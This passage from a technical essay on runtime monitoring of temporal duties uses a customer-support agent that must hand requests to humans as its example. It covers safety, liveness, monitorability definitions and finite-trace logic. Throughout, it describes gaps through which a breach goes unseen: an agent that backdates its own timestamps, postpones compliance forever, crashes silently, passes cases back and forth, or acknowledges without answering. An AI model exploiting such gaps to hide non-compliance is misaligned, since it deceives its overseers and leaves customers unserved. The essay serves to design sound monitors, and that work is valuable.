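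The assumption is also harmless in practice. Amara and colleagues argue that no real system can produce a Zeno trace. They also note that every finite log is the beginning of some time-divergent trace, so a supervisor who makes the assumption never has to reject a log as impossible.

Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) makes the role of this assumption explicit by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition on traces. Henzinger's doctoral thesis, *The Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), gives the definitions and works through bounded response as an example. Let Φ be the set of traces that meet the condition, and let P be a property.

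- P is a *safety property relative to Φ* if every trace in Φ that breaks P has a finite prefix with no continuation that is in both Φ and P.
- P is a *liveness property relative to Φ* if every finite prefix of a trace in Φ has a continuation that is in both Φ and P.

The same duty can then belong to different classes, depending on what the supervisor may assume about the recorded times.

| Assumption about the times | Class of the bounded-response duty |
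|---|---|
| None | Liveness |
| Times never decrease | Neither safety nor liveness |
| Times never decrease and pass every limit | Safety |

Without any assumption about timestamps, an event recorded after minute 25 may carry the time "minute 19". Any log can then continue with a backdated handover that satisfies the formula. This matters in practice if the agent writes its own timestamps, because a supervisor must rule out backdating to prove that a handover was late.

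If times never decrease but may stay the same, a log that runs past the deadline without a response is a bad prefix, so the duty is not a liveness property. Henzinger shows that it is not a safety property either, using a trace in which the request and all later events happen at time 0 and no response ever comes. This trace violates the duty, but after any finite part of it, a response at time 0 would still be on time.

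The thesis also shows that deleting the times from all the traces that satisfy a bounded-response duty leaves exactly the sequences that satisfy the eventual-compliance duty. The order of events alone therefore defines a liveness property, which becomes a safety property only when the times are included.

Time divergence is itself a liveness property, since any finite log can continue with later and later events. In a sense, the deadline moves the liveness requirement from the agent to the clock. An agent under the eventual-compliance duty can postpone acting forever, but under the bounded-response duty the supervisor only has to wait for the deadline, which always passes. Henzinger concludes that engineers can write such a duty in the intuitive form "something happens soon" and still prove it with the simpler methods for safety properties.

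He also proves that a safety property relative to one condition remains a safety property relative to any stricter one. So knowing more about which traces are possible can only help a supervisor prove a breach, as it did with the clinic that shredded a patient's records.

Time divergence does not help if the rules contradict each other. In *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, Abadi and Lamport (1992) treat the current time as an ordinary variable of the system and express a deadline by forbidding that variable to pass a certain value before the required action occurs. If such a formula were read as instructions, the program would meet its deadlines by stopping the clock. Abadi and Lamport reply that the formula describes only which behaviour is acceptable, not how the system produces it.

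They warn, however, against rules that can stop time from advancing. In their example, a queue must send each message after a minimum wait and before a maximum wait. If the minimum is longer than the maximum, time cannot advance beyond the maximum once a message is ready to send. Requiring time to increase without bound does not repair the rules, because this leaves only traces in which nobody sends the queue a message.

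A support agent would face the same contradiction if it had to wait at least 15 minutes before a handover but also make the handover within 10. The first request would already be a bad prefix, and the monitor would report a breach caused by the rules rather than the agent. Abadi and Lamport prove that, for rules that set time limits on individual actions, this problem does not arise if each minimum is no longer than the corresponding maximum and some technical conditions hold.

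Engineers can also use time divergence to search for breaches before a system runs. *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications* (2010) presents a search command that assumes time divergence. The command is for Real-Time Maude, a tool for modelling systems with clocks. One model of a medical system has infinitely many states because it contains a clock that never stops counting, so an ordinary check of the whole model would never finish. The search command still found a breach of a bounded-response duty in it. If an infinite model contains no breach, the search may run for ever, so it can find a breach but cannot confirm that there is none.

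### When the agent falls silent

In the example log, the agent misses its deadline once minute 20 has passed, but the monitor reports the breach only at minute 25. The monitor runs its steps only when an event arrives, and none arrives between minutes 18 and 25.

A worse case is an agent that crashes after minute 18 and records nothing more. The value of *oldest* then stays at 10, the verdict remains "inconclusive", and the monitor never reports the breach. If the agent had kept working without answering the customer, the monitor would have reported the breach at the agent's next event.

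This does not contradict the proof. Time divergence is an assumption about the times of events, so it holds only if events keep occurring. In the definitions Amara and colleagues use, every infinite trace contains further actions after any point. A crashed agent produces no more actions, even though time goes on.

The monitor therefore needs a clock that does not depend on the agent, such as a timer. When the monitor stores a request time in *oldest*, it sets the timer to that time plus d, and it cancels the timer when compliance arrives. If the deadline passes first, the monitor immediately outputs "violated". In the example, the supervisor would learn of the breach just after minute 20.

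The other solution is a *heartbeat*, an event that a separate clock adds to the log at regular intervals. The monitor treats it as other work. With a heartbeat at every full minute, the monitor compares the times at minute 20, when a handover would still be on time, and again at minute 21, when it reports the breach. The report comes at most one interval after the deadline, and the log continues past every deadline even if the agent records nothing.

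The heartbeat must come from outside the agent's own program, because otherwise it would stop when the program crashed. A supervisor could notice that the heartbeat had stopped only by comparing it with another clock.

Both solutions also rely on the log being complete. Suppose the agent hands the case over at minute 19, but the record takes 3 minutes to reach the monitor. A timer that runs out at minute 20 would then wrongly report a breach. The original monitor avoids this error if records arrive in order, because by the time it receives an event from minute 25, it has already received all earlier records.

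If records never take longer than 3 minutes, the monitor can wait until minute 23 has passed before it reports a breach. But if the delay has no limit, a missing record never proves a breach, because the record of a punctual handover may still be on its way. The supervisor then faces the same problem as with the eventual-compliance duty, except that the unlimited wait is for the record instead of the handover.

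### Counting steps instead of minutes

A deadline can also count the agent's steps. The company might require a handover within three steps of the request, where each recorded event is one step. Heim and Dimitrova treat "within 50 steps" as "now, or within 49 steps from the next step", and repeat this until no steps remain. If the system has still not complied, it has broken the rule.

In the example log, the request comes at minute 10, and the agent then takes three steps, at minutes 14, 18 and 25. A limit of two steps makes the breach provable at minute 18, when the customer has waited only 8 minutes. A limit of three steps makes it provable at minute 25.

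One theoretical advantage of a step limit is that it needs no assumption about the clock. Even in the Zeno trace, where the agent works at minutes 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, a three-step limit produces a bad prefix at the third piece of work.

The number of steps is a poor measure of how long the customer waits. A fast agent can use up three steps in a fraction of a second, and a crashed agent takes none. If the company suspends the agent for an hour, the count stops for that hour while the customer keeps waiting. A timer or heartbeat does not help, because the agent still has steps left.

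Abadi and Lamport define two kinds of timer that offer a middle way for actions that are possible only some of the time. A *persistent* timer counts the total time the action has been possible, and a *volatile* timer restarts whenever the action becomes possible again. We can apply them to suspension by treating a handover as impossible while the agent is suspended.

Suppose an agent has 10 minutes to respond to a customer. The customer asks at minute 10, the company suspends the agent at minute 16, and the agent resumes at minute 26. If the limit counts only the time when the agent isn't suspended, the agent has used 6 minutes and has until minute 30 to respond. If the limit counts all elapsed time, the deadline passed at minute 20, during the suspension.

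| What the 10 minutes measure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Clock time | Minute 20 |
| Total time in operation (persistent timer) | Minute 30 |
| Uninterrupted time in operation (volatile timer) | Minute 36 |

If somebody suspends the agent briefly every 9 minutes, the volatile timer never runs out and the customer can wait forever. The persistent timer still runs out, because the agent's time in operation adds up to 10 minutes. But if the agent never resumes after minute 16, neither timer reaches its limit.

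A deadline set in clock time always arrives, but one set in steps or time in operation arrives only if the agent keeps running. So a company that wants to be able to prove every failure to answer in time must set the deadline in clock time and run the timer outside the agent. The agent may then miss the deadline because somebody suspended it, so the log should record suspensions as well as requests and handovers.

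## What "monitorable" means, tested on five duties

A monitor can catch every breach of a duty that sets a deadline in clock time, but no breach of a duty that says only "eventually". Many duties lie between these two. Researchers call a duty *monitorable* if it is worth giving to a monitor, but they disagree about what makes it worthwhile. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) found properties that are monitorable under one published definition but not under another, and serious errors in some often-cited definitions.

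Every definition below requires the monitor to be *sound*, or impartial. Soundness alone achieves little, because a program that outputs "inconclusive" forever is sound for every duty. The definitions differ in how much more they require.

### The definitions

An *extension* of a log is the log followed by finitely many further events, or by none. For a property P, the main definitions are:

- *Some bad prefix*: at least one finite log proves a breach of P.
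- *Some good or bad prefix*: at least one finite log proves either a breach of P or its fulfilment.
- *No ugly prefix*: every finite log has an extension that proves a breach of P or its fulfilment. A log without such an extension is an *ugly prefix*.
- *Violation-complete monitor*: some sound monitor outputs "violated" after finitely many events on every trace that breaks P.
- *Satisfaction-complete monitor*: some sound monitor outputs "satisfied" after finitely many events on every trace that satisfies P.

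Researchers often credit Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks with the definition "some good or bad prefix", but some credit them with "no ugly prefix" instead. The confusion comes from their 2006 paper, which defines monitorability for a property together with a particular log and requires that log to have a good or bad extension. A definition for the property alone must require this of either at least one log, which gives "some good or bad prefix", or every log, which gives "no ugly prefix". According to Aceto and colleagues, later authors more often require it of every log. Pnueli and Zaks probably meant one log, because they call a property non-monitorable when no log qualifies.

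Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require that no prefix be ugly. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) restates this as the requirement that some finite continuation can always turn what the observer has seen so far into a "finite witness". He adds that the class of properties meeting this requirement is strictly larger than the class of safety properties.

The term "strongly monitorable" has two meanings. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for properties with no ugly prefix. Amjad and colleagues use it only for properties where every trace has a good or bad prefix. They define the *frontier* of a property as the set of traces that have neither, so their definition requires an empty frontier. The first definition is weaker. It allows traces in the frontier as long as every finite log has at least one continuation outside it. In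 topological terms, this means the frontier has an empty interior.

For example, suppose the agent must hand over at least one case, with no deadline. The trace in which it never does so is in the frontier, but every log that begins this trace can still be followed by a handover. The duty is therefore strongly monitorable under Grosen and colleagues' definition but not under Amjad and colleagues' definition.

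A violation-complete monitor catches every breach of a duty. A sound monitor may output "violated" only on a bad prefix, so it can be violation-complete only if every trace that breaks the duty has a bad prefix, which makes the duty a safety property. Aceto and colleagues prove that violation-complete monitors exist for exactly the safety properties, and satisfaction-complete monitors for exactly the guarantee properties. Amara and colleagues use the same two kinds of completeness for rules with time limits, but require them only on time-divergent traces. They call a formula monitorable if it has at least one of the two kinds of monitor.

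All these definitions assume that a verdict is final. If a monitor may revise its verdicts, far more properties are monitorable. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property is then monitorable under one definition by Yliès Falcone and colleagues.

### Which definition implies which

If a duty has a violation-complete monitor, it has no ugly prefix. To see why, take any log x.

1. Suppose some continuation of x breaks the duty. The resulting trace has a bad prefix. If that prefix ends within x, then x is already bad. Otherwise it is an extension of x. In both cases x has a bad extension.
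2. Suppose no continuation of x breaks the duty. Then x is a good prefix.

Either way, x is not ugly. The same argument works for a satisfaction-complete monitor, with "good" and "bad" exchanged. If no prefix is ugly, then the empty log has a good or bad extension, so some good or bad prefix exists. The three conditions, from strictest to most lenient, are therefore that a violation-complete or satisfaction-complete monitor exists, that no prefix is ugly, and that some prefix is good or bad.

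"Some bad prefix" does not fit into this order. It follows from a violation-complete monitor if an agent can break the duty at all, and it implies "some good or bad prefix". But a duty with a bad prefix can also have ugly ones. Suppose the agent must open with a greeting and must eventually comply with every request. A log that opens with anything else is bad, but after the greeting only the eventual-compliance duty remains, and every log is ugly. A duty without ugly prefixes can also lack a bad one, as two of the following duties show.

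### The five duties

In the formulas, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the event a is a message that acknowledges a request.

- *Some day*: the agent hands over some case some day, whether or not anybody asks. ◇c
- *First request*: if anybody asks, the agent eventually complies with the first request. □¬r ∨ ◇(r ∧ ◇c)
- *Every request*: the agent eventually complies with every request. □(r → ◇c)
- *Deadline*: the agent complies with every request within 10 minutes. □(r → ◇≤10 c)
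- *Split*: the agent acknowledges every request within 5 minutes and eventually complies with it. □(r → ◇≤5 a) ∧ □(r → ◇c)

The formula for the first request holds in two cases. Either no request ever occurs, or compliance follows some request and therefore also follows the first one.

| Duty | Some bad prefix | Some good or bad prefix | No ugly prefix | Violation-complete monitor | Satisfaction-complete monitor |
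|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some day | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First request | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Every request | no | no | no | no | no |
| Deadline | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Split | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The some-day duty has good prefixes but no bad or ugly ones. Every trace that satisfies it contains a first handover, so a monitor can confirm each one. In the example log, the verdict is "satisfied" from minute 7 onwards.

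The duty to comply eventually with every request has neither good nor bad prefixes, so every log is ugly, including the empty one. Grosen and colleagues call monitoring this property "futile".

Every breach of the deadline duty has a bad prefix, so the duty has a violation-complete monitor. It has no good or ugly prefixes, because any log turns bad if a new customer asks and the agent does only other work for the next 11 minutes.

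### A monitorable duty whose breach never shows

Suppose the company requires compliance only with the first request. If the log contains no request yet, a request and a handover can follow. If the first request is unanswered, a handover can follow. In each case the extended log is a good prefix, so no log is ugly. The duty is monitorable by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's definition, and Grosen and colleagues would call it strongly monitorable.

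But no log is bad, for the same reason. If the first customer asks and the agent does other work forever, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" after every event. "Monitorable" here means only that the monitor can always still report that the duty has been met. In the example log, it reports this at minute 7, when the first customer reaches a human. It can then stop, although the second customer is still waiting at minute 25.

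The monitor also misses some traces that satisfy the duty. If nobody ever asks, the agent satisfies the duty, but no finite log can prove this, because a customer could still ask and get no answer. The duty therefore has no satisfaction-complete monitor either, so it is not monitorable under Amara and colleagues' definition.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from software in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*. A component that registers for an event must unregister at some later time, and their tool starts a separate monitor at each registration. The case in which nobody asks therefore never arises, and the monitor can confirm every trace that satisfies the rule, but it still never detects a breach. A programmer who knows only that the rule is monitorable may write a breach alarm that never goes off.

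To prevent this, Chen and colleagues divide the properties that have no ugly prefixes into three groups, according to whether a monitor can detect only satisfaction, only violation, or both. Their program, Monic, finds which group a formula belongs to. They ran it on 97 formulas from Dwyer and colleagues' collection of specification patterns.

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Only satisfaction detectable | 6 |
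| Only violation detectable | 40 |
| Both detectable | 9 |
| Some prefix is ugly | 42 |

So six of the 55 formulas that count as monitorable have breaches that no monitor can detect. Monic took 0.07 seconds to classify the whole collection. Its results differed on one formula from an earlier classification that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart made by hand, and a check of the monitor for that formula supported Monic.

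### Acknowledge soon, finish eventually

Many companies promise a quick acknowledgement but set no deadline for the answer. The split duty has this form, and a monitor can detect some breaches of it. If a customer asks at minute 0 and the log reaches minute 6 without an acknowledgement, the agent has broken the duty.

A missing handover, however, never leads to a verdict. The split duty has exactly the same bad prefixes as the acknowledgement rule alone:

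1. A log that is bad for the acknowledgement rule is also bad for the split duty, because the split duty includes that rule.
2. Take a log that is not bad for the acknowledgement rule. The agent can then still acknowledge all pending requests in time. Let it do so, then hand the case over, and then do other work forever. The trace satisfies both halves of the split duty, so the log is not bad for the split duty.

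Suppose the other work at minutes 3 and 14 of the example log consisted of acknowledgements. The customers waited 3 and 4 minutes for them, so both acknowledgements were in time. The verdict at minute 25 is "inconclusive", and it stays that way no matter how long the second customer waits for a human. This monitor will never report a violation by an agent that acknowledges every request immediately but never hands over a case.

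The duty still has no ugly prefix. After any log, a new customer might ask and get no acknowledgement for 6 minutes, which would settle the verdict. The definition requires only that some future event could lead to a verdict, even if that event has nothing to do with the customer who is already waiting.

Aceto and colleagues show how far the definitions diverge using a property with the same structure, which requires that failure never occurs and that success eventually does. It has no ugly prefix, but it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. They write that a monitor can recognise some violations and some satisfactions. The claim about satisfactions must be a slip, because a failure can follow any log, so no log proves that the property holds.

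The three groups of Chen and colleagues do not show the gap either. Their program would put the deadline duty and the split duty in the same group, "only violation detectable", if it could read time limits, because under either duty every log has a bad extension and none has a good one. The label is correct for both, but a monitor catches every breach of the deadline duty and only the late acknowledgements under the split duty. Chen and colleagues give the same label to the rule that a component must receive a notification before it unregisters, which has the same form as the rule that the agent must hand the case over before closing it. A component that waits forever without either event breaks the notification rule, and a monitor cannot detect the breach.

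The split duty is also outside Manna and Pnueli's obligation class, because the proof for the eventual-compliance duty also works here if the agent acknowledges every request in time. So some properties without ugly prefixes are not obligation properties, even though every obligation property is free of ugly prefixes.

What the supervisor knows about the system can also change whether a duty is monitorable. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) points out that assumptions about the system can make a monitorable property non-monitorable, or the reverse. Suppose a separate mail server sends the acknowledgements, and engineers have proved that it always sends them on time. The split duty then requires the same as the eventual-compliance duty on every trace that remains possible, so every log is ugly.

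### What the weaker definitions are good for

"Some good or bad prefix" is a useful test to apply before building a monitor. If a duty fails it, the monitor will output "inconclusive" forever, so the company doesn't need to build one. For rules with time limits, Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can carry out this test if the rule is given as a deterministic automaton with clocks, a machine whose next step is fixed by the event and its time. They also prove that no program can carry out the test for all nondeterministic ones.

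Their definition of a log also covers an agent that falls silent. An observation consists of the events so far and the current time, which may be later than the last event, so a verdict can change merely because time passes. From this, their method computes the minimum time before any verdict is possible. Under the deadline duty, if a customer asks at minute 10, no verdict on that request is possible until minute 20 has passed, so the supervisor learns nothing by checking earlier.

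A supervisor can stop monitoring once the log is an ugly prefix. Ferrando and Cardoso add a fourth verdict, "give up", which the monitor outputs as soon as this happens. They start from the usual monitor, a machine with finitely many states, and check for each inconclusive state whether any path leads to "satisfied" or "violated". If none does, they relabel the state "give up".

One of their examples is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. Its readings must stay low until one of two things happens:

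- The radiation is high. The rover must then move to a decontamination zone at some time.
- The radiation is medium. The rover must then keep inspecting the tanks, again and again, forever.

This property has good prefixes, such as a high reading followed by the move, and bad ones, such as a move while the readings are still low. After a medium reading, the log is an ugly prefix, because no finite number of inspections shows that the rover will continue or that it will stop. The monitor stops at that point, which frees its memory and computing power for other tasks. Monitoring is useful until then, but a rule that allows no ugly prefixes would have excluded the property altogether.

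Chen and colleagues use the same check to save memory when a system runs thousands of monitors, for instance one for each pair of component and event. The system can delete any monitor that can no longer reach a verdict someone has asked for. A supervisor who wants to hear only about breaches could therefore delete a monitor for the first-request duty before it reads any events.

Neither method helps with the split duty. It has no ugly prefix, so a monitor designed to give up once a verdict becomes impossible never gives up, even if the agent never hands over a case.

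### Which definition to ask for

A supervisor who wants to detect breaches should ask for a violation-complete monitor. The other definitions guarantee at most that some breach is detectable, and the first-request duty lacks even that guarantee. Completeness also lets the supervisor infer compliance when the monitor reports no violation. If a violation-complete monitor for the deadline duty never outputs "violated" on an endless run, the agent has kept the duty. If a monitor for the split duty never outputs "violated", the agent has acknowledged every request in time but may have answered none of them.

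The wording of a rule often shows whether such a monitor exists. Amara and colleagues prove a test for metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to temporal logic. The test applies to a formula written with "until" as its only temporal symbol. The formula has a violation-complete monitor if every "until" without an upper time limit stands under an odd number of negations, and a satisfaction-complete monitor if every such "until" stands under an even number.

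The diamond is a special case of "until", and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ. The eventual-compliance duty then becomes

¬◇(r ∧ ¬◇c)

In words, there is never a request with no compliance after it. The outer diamond is under one negation and the inner diamond is under two, so the formula passes neither test. In the deadline duty, the inner diamond has a limit and no longer counts. That leaves only the outer diamond, which is under one negation, so the formula passes the test for violations. One half of the split duty is the formula above, without the limit, so the split duty fails both tests.

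A formula can fail the test even when a suitable monitor exists. For example, ◇c ∨ ¬◇c fails the test for violations, but no agent can break it, so a monitor that reports nothing misses no violations. For the duties in the table, the arguments about prefixes establish whether a suitable monitor exists.

If a duty has no violation-complete monitor, part of it may still have one. This is the safety part from Alpern and Schneider's theorem, which Amjad and colleagues call the *safety closure*. It is the smallest safety property that contains the duty. For the split duty, it is the acknowledgement rule. For the first-request and eventual-compliance duties, it is the set of all traces, so no monitor can show a breach. A company with a split duty should therefore describe its monitor as a check on acknowledgements, not handovers.

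Violation-completeness doesn't limit how late a monitor may report a breach. A duty to comply within 10 years has a violation-complete monitor, but a customer who gets no answer has to wait 10 years for it to report the breach. So a supervisor should also ask how soon after a request the monitor can report one.

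## When the run ends with the request unanswered

The proof that no log can show a breach of "eventually comply" relies on being able to add a handover after the last event. If the agent's run really ended at minute 25, no handover can follow, so the supervisor can report a breach even though the company set no deadline.

However, the supervisor has to know that the run is over. A *completed run* has ended, whereas a *cut-off log* records a run that may still be going on after observation has stopped.

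### Temporal logic for runs that end

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study a version of temporal logic for completed runs. It uses the same symbols as before, but ◇ and □ cover only the positions up to the last event, so "eventually" means "before the run ends". A completed run satisfies □(r → ◇c) if no request is pending after the last event, and violates it otherwise. A supervisor can therefore also prove that the agent fulfilled the duty, which is impossible while new requests might still come in.

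Some formulas change their meaning more than this one on finite traces. □◇c means that compliance occurs infinitely often on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means only that the last event is a compliance, because no later event can make ◇c true at the last position. De Giacomo and Vardi show that ◇□c means the same as □◇c on finite traces, although the two formulas have very different meanings on infinite ones. The eventual-compliance duty keeps a sensible meaning because it has an "if … then" between its box and its diamond.

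De Giacomo and Vardi also translate their finite traces into infinite ones. They add a marker that is true during the run and false for ever afterwards, and require every "eventually" to be satisfied while the marker is true. Repeating the last state for ever, as Alpern and Schneider do, would give the same verdict on the example log. But it would represent a run that ended at minute 25 as an agent that keeps working and never answers, so an explicit marker is safer.

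If we record the end of the run as an event e, the duty becomes

□(r → (¬e U c))

This is the earlier rule about closing a case, with the end of the run replacing the closing. It has the same weakness, since no log shows the breach if e never occurs. A check at the end of the run therefore catches every breach only if every run ends.

### The same seven events with two verdicts

We number the events of the example log from 0 to 6, so the request at minute 10 is event 3. Suppose first that the run ended at minute 25.

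1. Event 6 is the last one, so ◇c is true at position 3 only if one of the events 3 to 6 is a compliance.
2. These events are a request and three pieces of other work, so ◇c is false at position 3.
3. Event 3 is a request, so r → ◇c is false there, and □(r → ◇c) is false for the run as a whole.

The verdict is "violated". Now suppose that only the recording stopped at minute 25.

1. The agent may hand the case over at minute 26 and the run may end then, in which case the agent has fulfilled the duty.
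2. The run may also end without any further event, in which case the agent has broken it.

The agent might still comply, or it might never do so, so the verdict is "inconclusive". This would hold even if the supervisor knew that the run would eventually end, because the agent could still comply before then. If the supervisor also knew the latest possible end, say minute 60, that time would act as a deadline for every request.

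The seven events are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the cases apart. An idle agent, a broken recorder and a finished run all look the same in the log because no more records arrive. A heartbeat shows that the recorder still works, but not whether the agent has finished. The program that starts the agent can usually tell when the agent exits, so that program should record e. The monitor should use e only after all earlier records have arrived.

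### Whether an agent's run is ever complete

Amjad and colleagues, who defend infinite traces for monitoring, object that finite-trace logic describes completed traces, while a monitor's log is not a completed trace. The objection is correct for a log that has been cut off. Anyone who treated the example log as complete at minute 3 would have reported a breach, but the agent complied at minute 7.

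Many runs do end. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) write about business processes, where companies expect every instance to reach one of several planned end states. They treat the log of a running process as the prefix of a finite trace of unknown length.

The same holds for many software agents. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) monitor agents that use a large language model to choose which software tools to call. They define a session as a finite series of events, and the verdicts become final when the session ends. One of their examples, a duty to respond eventually to a trigger, stays open during the session and counts as failed if the session ends without the response. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise wait until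 the run ends to judge an obligation that depends on a later step.

This reply works only if the agent can no longer comply once the session ends. Suppose the company shuts the support agent down at minute 25, saves its memory and restarts it at minute 60, and the agent hands the case over at minute 61. The agent broke the duty in the first session if each session counts as a run, but fulfilled it after the customer had waited 51 minutes if both sessions belong to one run.

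Checking each session separately can also hide a breach. If the agent ignores the old case after the restart and nobody else asks, the second session's log contains no request, so a monitor that starts afresh reports "satisfied". The monitor must therefore carry pending requests from one session to the next. As long as somebody can restart the agent from its saved memory, the log up to minute 25 is a cut-off log for the duty owed to the customer. The verdict "violated" would be correct only for a stricter duty to comply within the same session.

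The end of a run is also unclear when one agent passes a case to another. Suppose the support agent gives the case to a second agent at minute 25 and stops, and the second agent gets the customer to a human at minute 27. Xiao and colleagues count the actions of other agents as part of an agent's environment. If the company does the same and accepts only a handover by the support agent itself, the verdict on the support agent's run is "violated", even though the customer reached a human.

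The company could instead count passing the case on as compliance. But then two agents can pass it back and forth forever. Each run ends with the final verdict "satisfied", yet the customer never reaches a human. This is the same problem as with the postponing agent, except that the delay is spread over infinitely many short runs. To avoid it, the company has to monitor the case across all the agents that work on it, but a case passed back and forth forever never ends, so a check at the end of the case never happens.

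An operator who chooses when to stop the run may also determine the verdict. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. The finite-trace verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. Similarly, the verdict on the example log is "satisfied" if the operator stops the run at minute 8 and "violated" if the operator stops it at minute 11.

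A good agent can do badly on such a check. Suppose a customer asks for a human every 5 minutes and always reaches one 3 minutes later. A request is then pending 3 minutes out of every 5, so if the operator stops the run at a random moment, the verdict has a 60% probability of being "violated". If each customer waits 7 minutes instead, somebody is always waiting after the first request. If the company also uses a separate formula for each customer, at least one verdict will be "violated" whenever the run stops from then on.

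An automatic time limit can also end a run before a request is answered, even if the operator didn't intend it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), for instance, still analyses runs that a timeout has cut short. It is fairer to stop accepting new requests, let the agent deal with the open ones, and then end the run. But if the agent postpones them for ever, the operator eventually has to end the run anyway, and this sets a deadline for every request still open.

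An operator can't make an agent that never answers look good by choosing when to stop the run, unless they stop it before the first request. The bias from this choice mainly affects requests that arrive shortly before the end, so the log should show who stopped the run and how long each pending request had waited.

### Verdicts while the run continues

Until the run ends, a monitor for the eventual-compliance duty can output only "inconclusive", whether or not a customer is waiting. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore proposed RV-LTL, a logic that keeps the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" but replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". When neither of the first two applies, the monitor treats the log as a completed run and outputs "presumably true" if that run would satisfy the duty and "presumably false" if it would not.

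Researchers who monitor business processes use similar verdicts. In *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2011) check these processes with *coloured automata*, machines whose states carry a colour for each verdict. De Giacomo and colleagues later proved this method correct. They call the interim verdicts "temporarily satisfied" and "temporarily violated". In his slides *Monitoring Business Metaconstraints*, Montali (2014) explains a temporary violation as "BAD now, could become OK in the future".

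De Giacomo and colleagues consider only finite continuations of the log, whereas RV-LTL uses infinite ones for its two final verdicts. Both approaches give the same verdicts for the two duties here.

The machine for the eventual-compliance duty needs only two states, "nothing pending" and "pending". A request moves it from the first to the second, compliance moves it back, and other work leaves the state unchanged. A completed run satisfies the duty if it ends in "nothing pending". We colour a state by whether a run that ended there would satisfy the duty, and by whether that verdict is temporary or permanent. A verdict is temporary if the machine can still reach a state with the opposite verdict, and permanent otherwise. Each state can reach the other, so neither verdict is ever permanent while the run continues.

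A 10-minute limit adds a third state, "too late", which the machine enters when a deadline passes without compliance. The machine can never leave this state, so the violation is permanent. The two duties get the following verdicts on the example log.

| Minute | Event | Comply eventually | Comply within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request (r) | presumably false | presumably false |
| 3 | other work (w) | presumably false | presumably false |
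| 7 | compliance (c) | presumably true | presumably true |
| 10 | request (r) | presumably false | presumably false |
| 14 | other work (w) | presumably false | presumably false |
| 18 | other work (w) | presumably false | presumably false |
| 25 | other work (w) | presumably false | violated |

The handover at minute 7 changes the verdict on both duties from "presumably false" to "presumably true". If another handover follows at minute 26, the verdict on the eventual-compliance duty returns to "presumably true", and the next request can change it back. The verdict on the 10-minute rule remains "violated", because the log at minute 25 is a bad prefix.

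For the eventual-compliance duty, the interim verdicts follow the same pattern as those of the revocable monitor described by Henzinger and Saraç, with "presumably" added. "Presumably false" means only that a request is pending, whether the customer asked one second ago or 15 years ago. As Amjad and colleagues explain, the verdict applies only if the run stops at that point. The word "presumably" is unfortunate because it suggests that the monitor estimates what will happen, which it does not. "Temporarily violated" has the same meaning but is no better, since it suggests that the agent will comply later.

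In the table, a request counts as unfulfilled even before its 10 minutes are up. This matters if the run ends at minute 18, when the second customer has waited only 8 minutes. On a strict reading, the agent has broken the 10-minute rule because no handover came, but on a lenient reading it hasn't, because it still had 2 minutes left when the run ended.

De Giacomo and colleagues use two symbols for "next" to express this choice. The strong one requires another event to follow, and the weak one is also true if the run ends. A company with a deadline has to choose between these readings. For the eventual-compliance duty, the weak reading is useless because every completed run satisfies "the agent complies, or the run ends".

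On the strict reading, some breaches can't be proved during the run, even with a deadline. The log at minute 18 is not a bad prefix, because a handover could follow at minute 19, but it is a breach if the run ends there, so even a deadline monitor needs a check at the end. Xiao and colleagues prove that the verdicts during and after a run agree if every breach has a bad prefix within the run, but this condition fails here. Amjad and colleagues state that the only interim verdict possible for a safety property is "presumably true". For the 10-minute rule, that holds only on the lenient reading.

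### A certain verdict that comes late

A supervisor that checks the log after the run ends can determine with certainty whether each request was answered. The check requires a complete log and proof that the run has ended, but no deadline, clock or knowledge of the agent's program.

The supervisor gets this answer only when the agent can no longer comply. A deadline monitor also reports a breach after it happens, but the agent may still be running, so the supervisor can tell it to hand the case over late.

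De Giacomo and colleagues address this situation with *compensation constraints*, which impose a second duty once an agent has permanently violated the first. For example, a company might require an agent that misses the 10-minute limit to apologise and offer a refund. But an agent permanently violates the eventual-compliance duty only when the run ends, when it can no longer compensate anybody, so someone else has to do it.

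The interim verdicts allow earlier action. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe rules that apply only while another duty is in a certain state. The company could forbid the agent to close a case while the verdict on the handover is "temporarily violated". A monitor could prove a breach of this rule at once, though the agent could obey it and still leave the customer waiting.

When a session is about to end, the monitor of Xiao and colleagues lists all pending duties and prompts the agent to fulfil them. It reports a failure only if the agent still does not respond. This requires knowing in advance that the session will end, which is impossible if the agent crashes. The company should also limit the number of reminders. If it never lets a run end while a request is pending, an agent that always postpones will run for ever, and the final check will never happen.

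If an agent stays in service for three years, a single check at the end comes too late to help most customers. The company can instead treat each customer's case as a separate run, so that when a case closes, a supervisor can check whether the agent met its duty to respond. A case that nobody closes still gets no final verdict.

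## What can still be concluded without a deadline

A supervisor who knows that a clinic has shredded the only copy of a patient's records can report a breach without any deadline, because the continuations of the log in which the clinic complies are no longer possible. A supervisor who can't rule out any continuation can still estimate the probability that the agent will never comply and measure how long the customer has waited so far.

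### Knowledge that creates bad prefixes

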